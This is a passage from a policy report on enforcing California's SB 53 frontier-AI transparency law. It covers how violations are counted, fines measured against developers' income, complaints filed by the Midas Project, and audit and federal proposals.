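SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. If each of the three models in the Midas Project's second complaint counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. If each missing tier counted separately, leaving out manipulation, it would be $9 million, or a little over an hour's income for the company. The fixed maximum of $1 million per violation is a greater burden on smaller companies. A developer just above the $500 million threshold would need about 17 hours to earn that much.

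If a one-day delay cost OpenAI 1% of that day's income, the company would lose $1.9 million, nearly twice the maximum fine for a violation. In the cost model, the penalty also includes legal costs and bad publicity, which must make up nearly all of the penalty for a company of this size. The fine can't explain why a large developer would follow a framework when doing so delays a release. It might explain why a company would do something cheap, such as publish a report on time, although even then embarrassment seems a stronger motive.

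By mid-November 2026, neither of the Midas Project's complaints had led to a publicly reported case under SB 53. The attorney general may be investigating, or may have decided that a penalty of up to $1 million wasn't worth the effort when older laws allow larger penalties.

### New York and Illinois

New York's law and Illinois's audit requirement have not yet taken effect, so all the evidence on compliance with American transparency laws comes from California and covers less than a year.

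Auditors could help with disputes like the one over OpenAI's missing risk tiers by examining the company's internal assessments to check whether it had followed its framework. Calvin told Mission Local that passing SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the state start work on mandatory audits earlier.

Congress may act before any state audit takes place. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposed a federal law in June 2026 that would adopt the approach of the California, New York and Illinois laws, and it also asked California to toughen SB 53.
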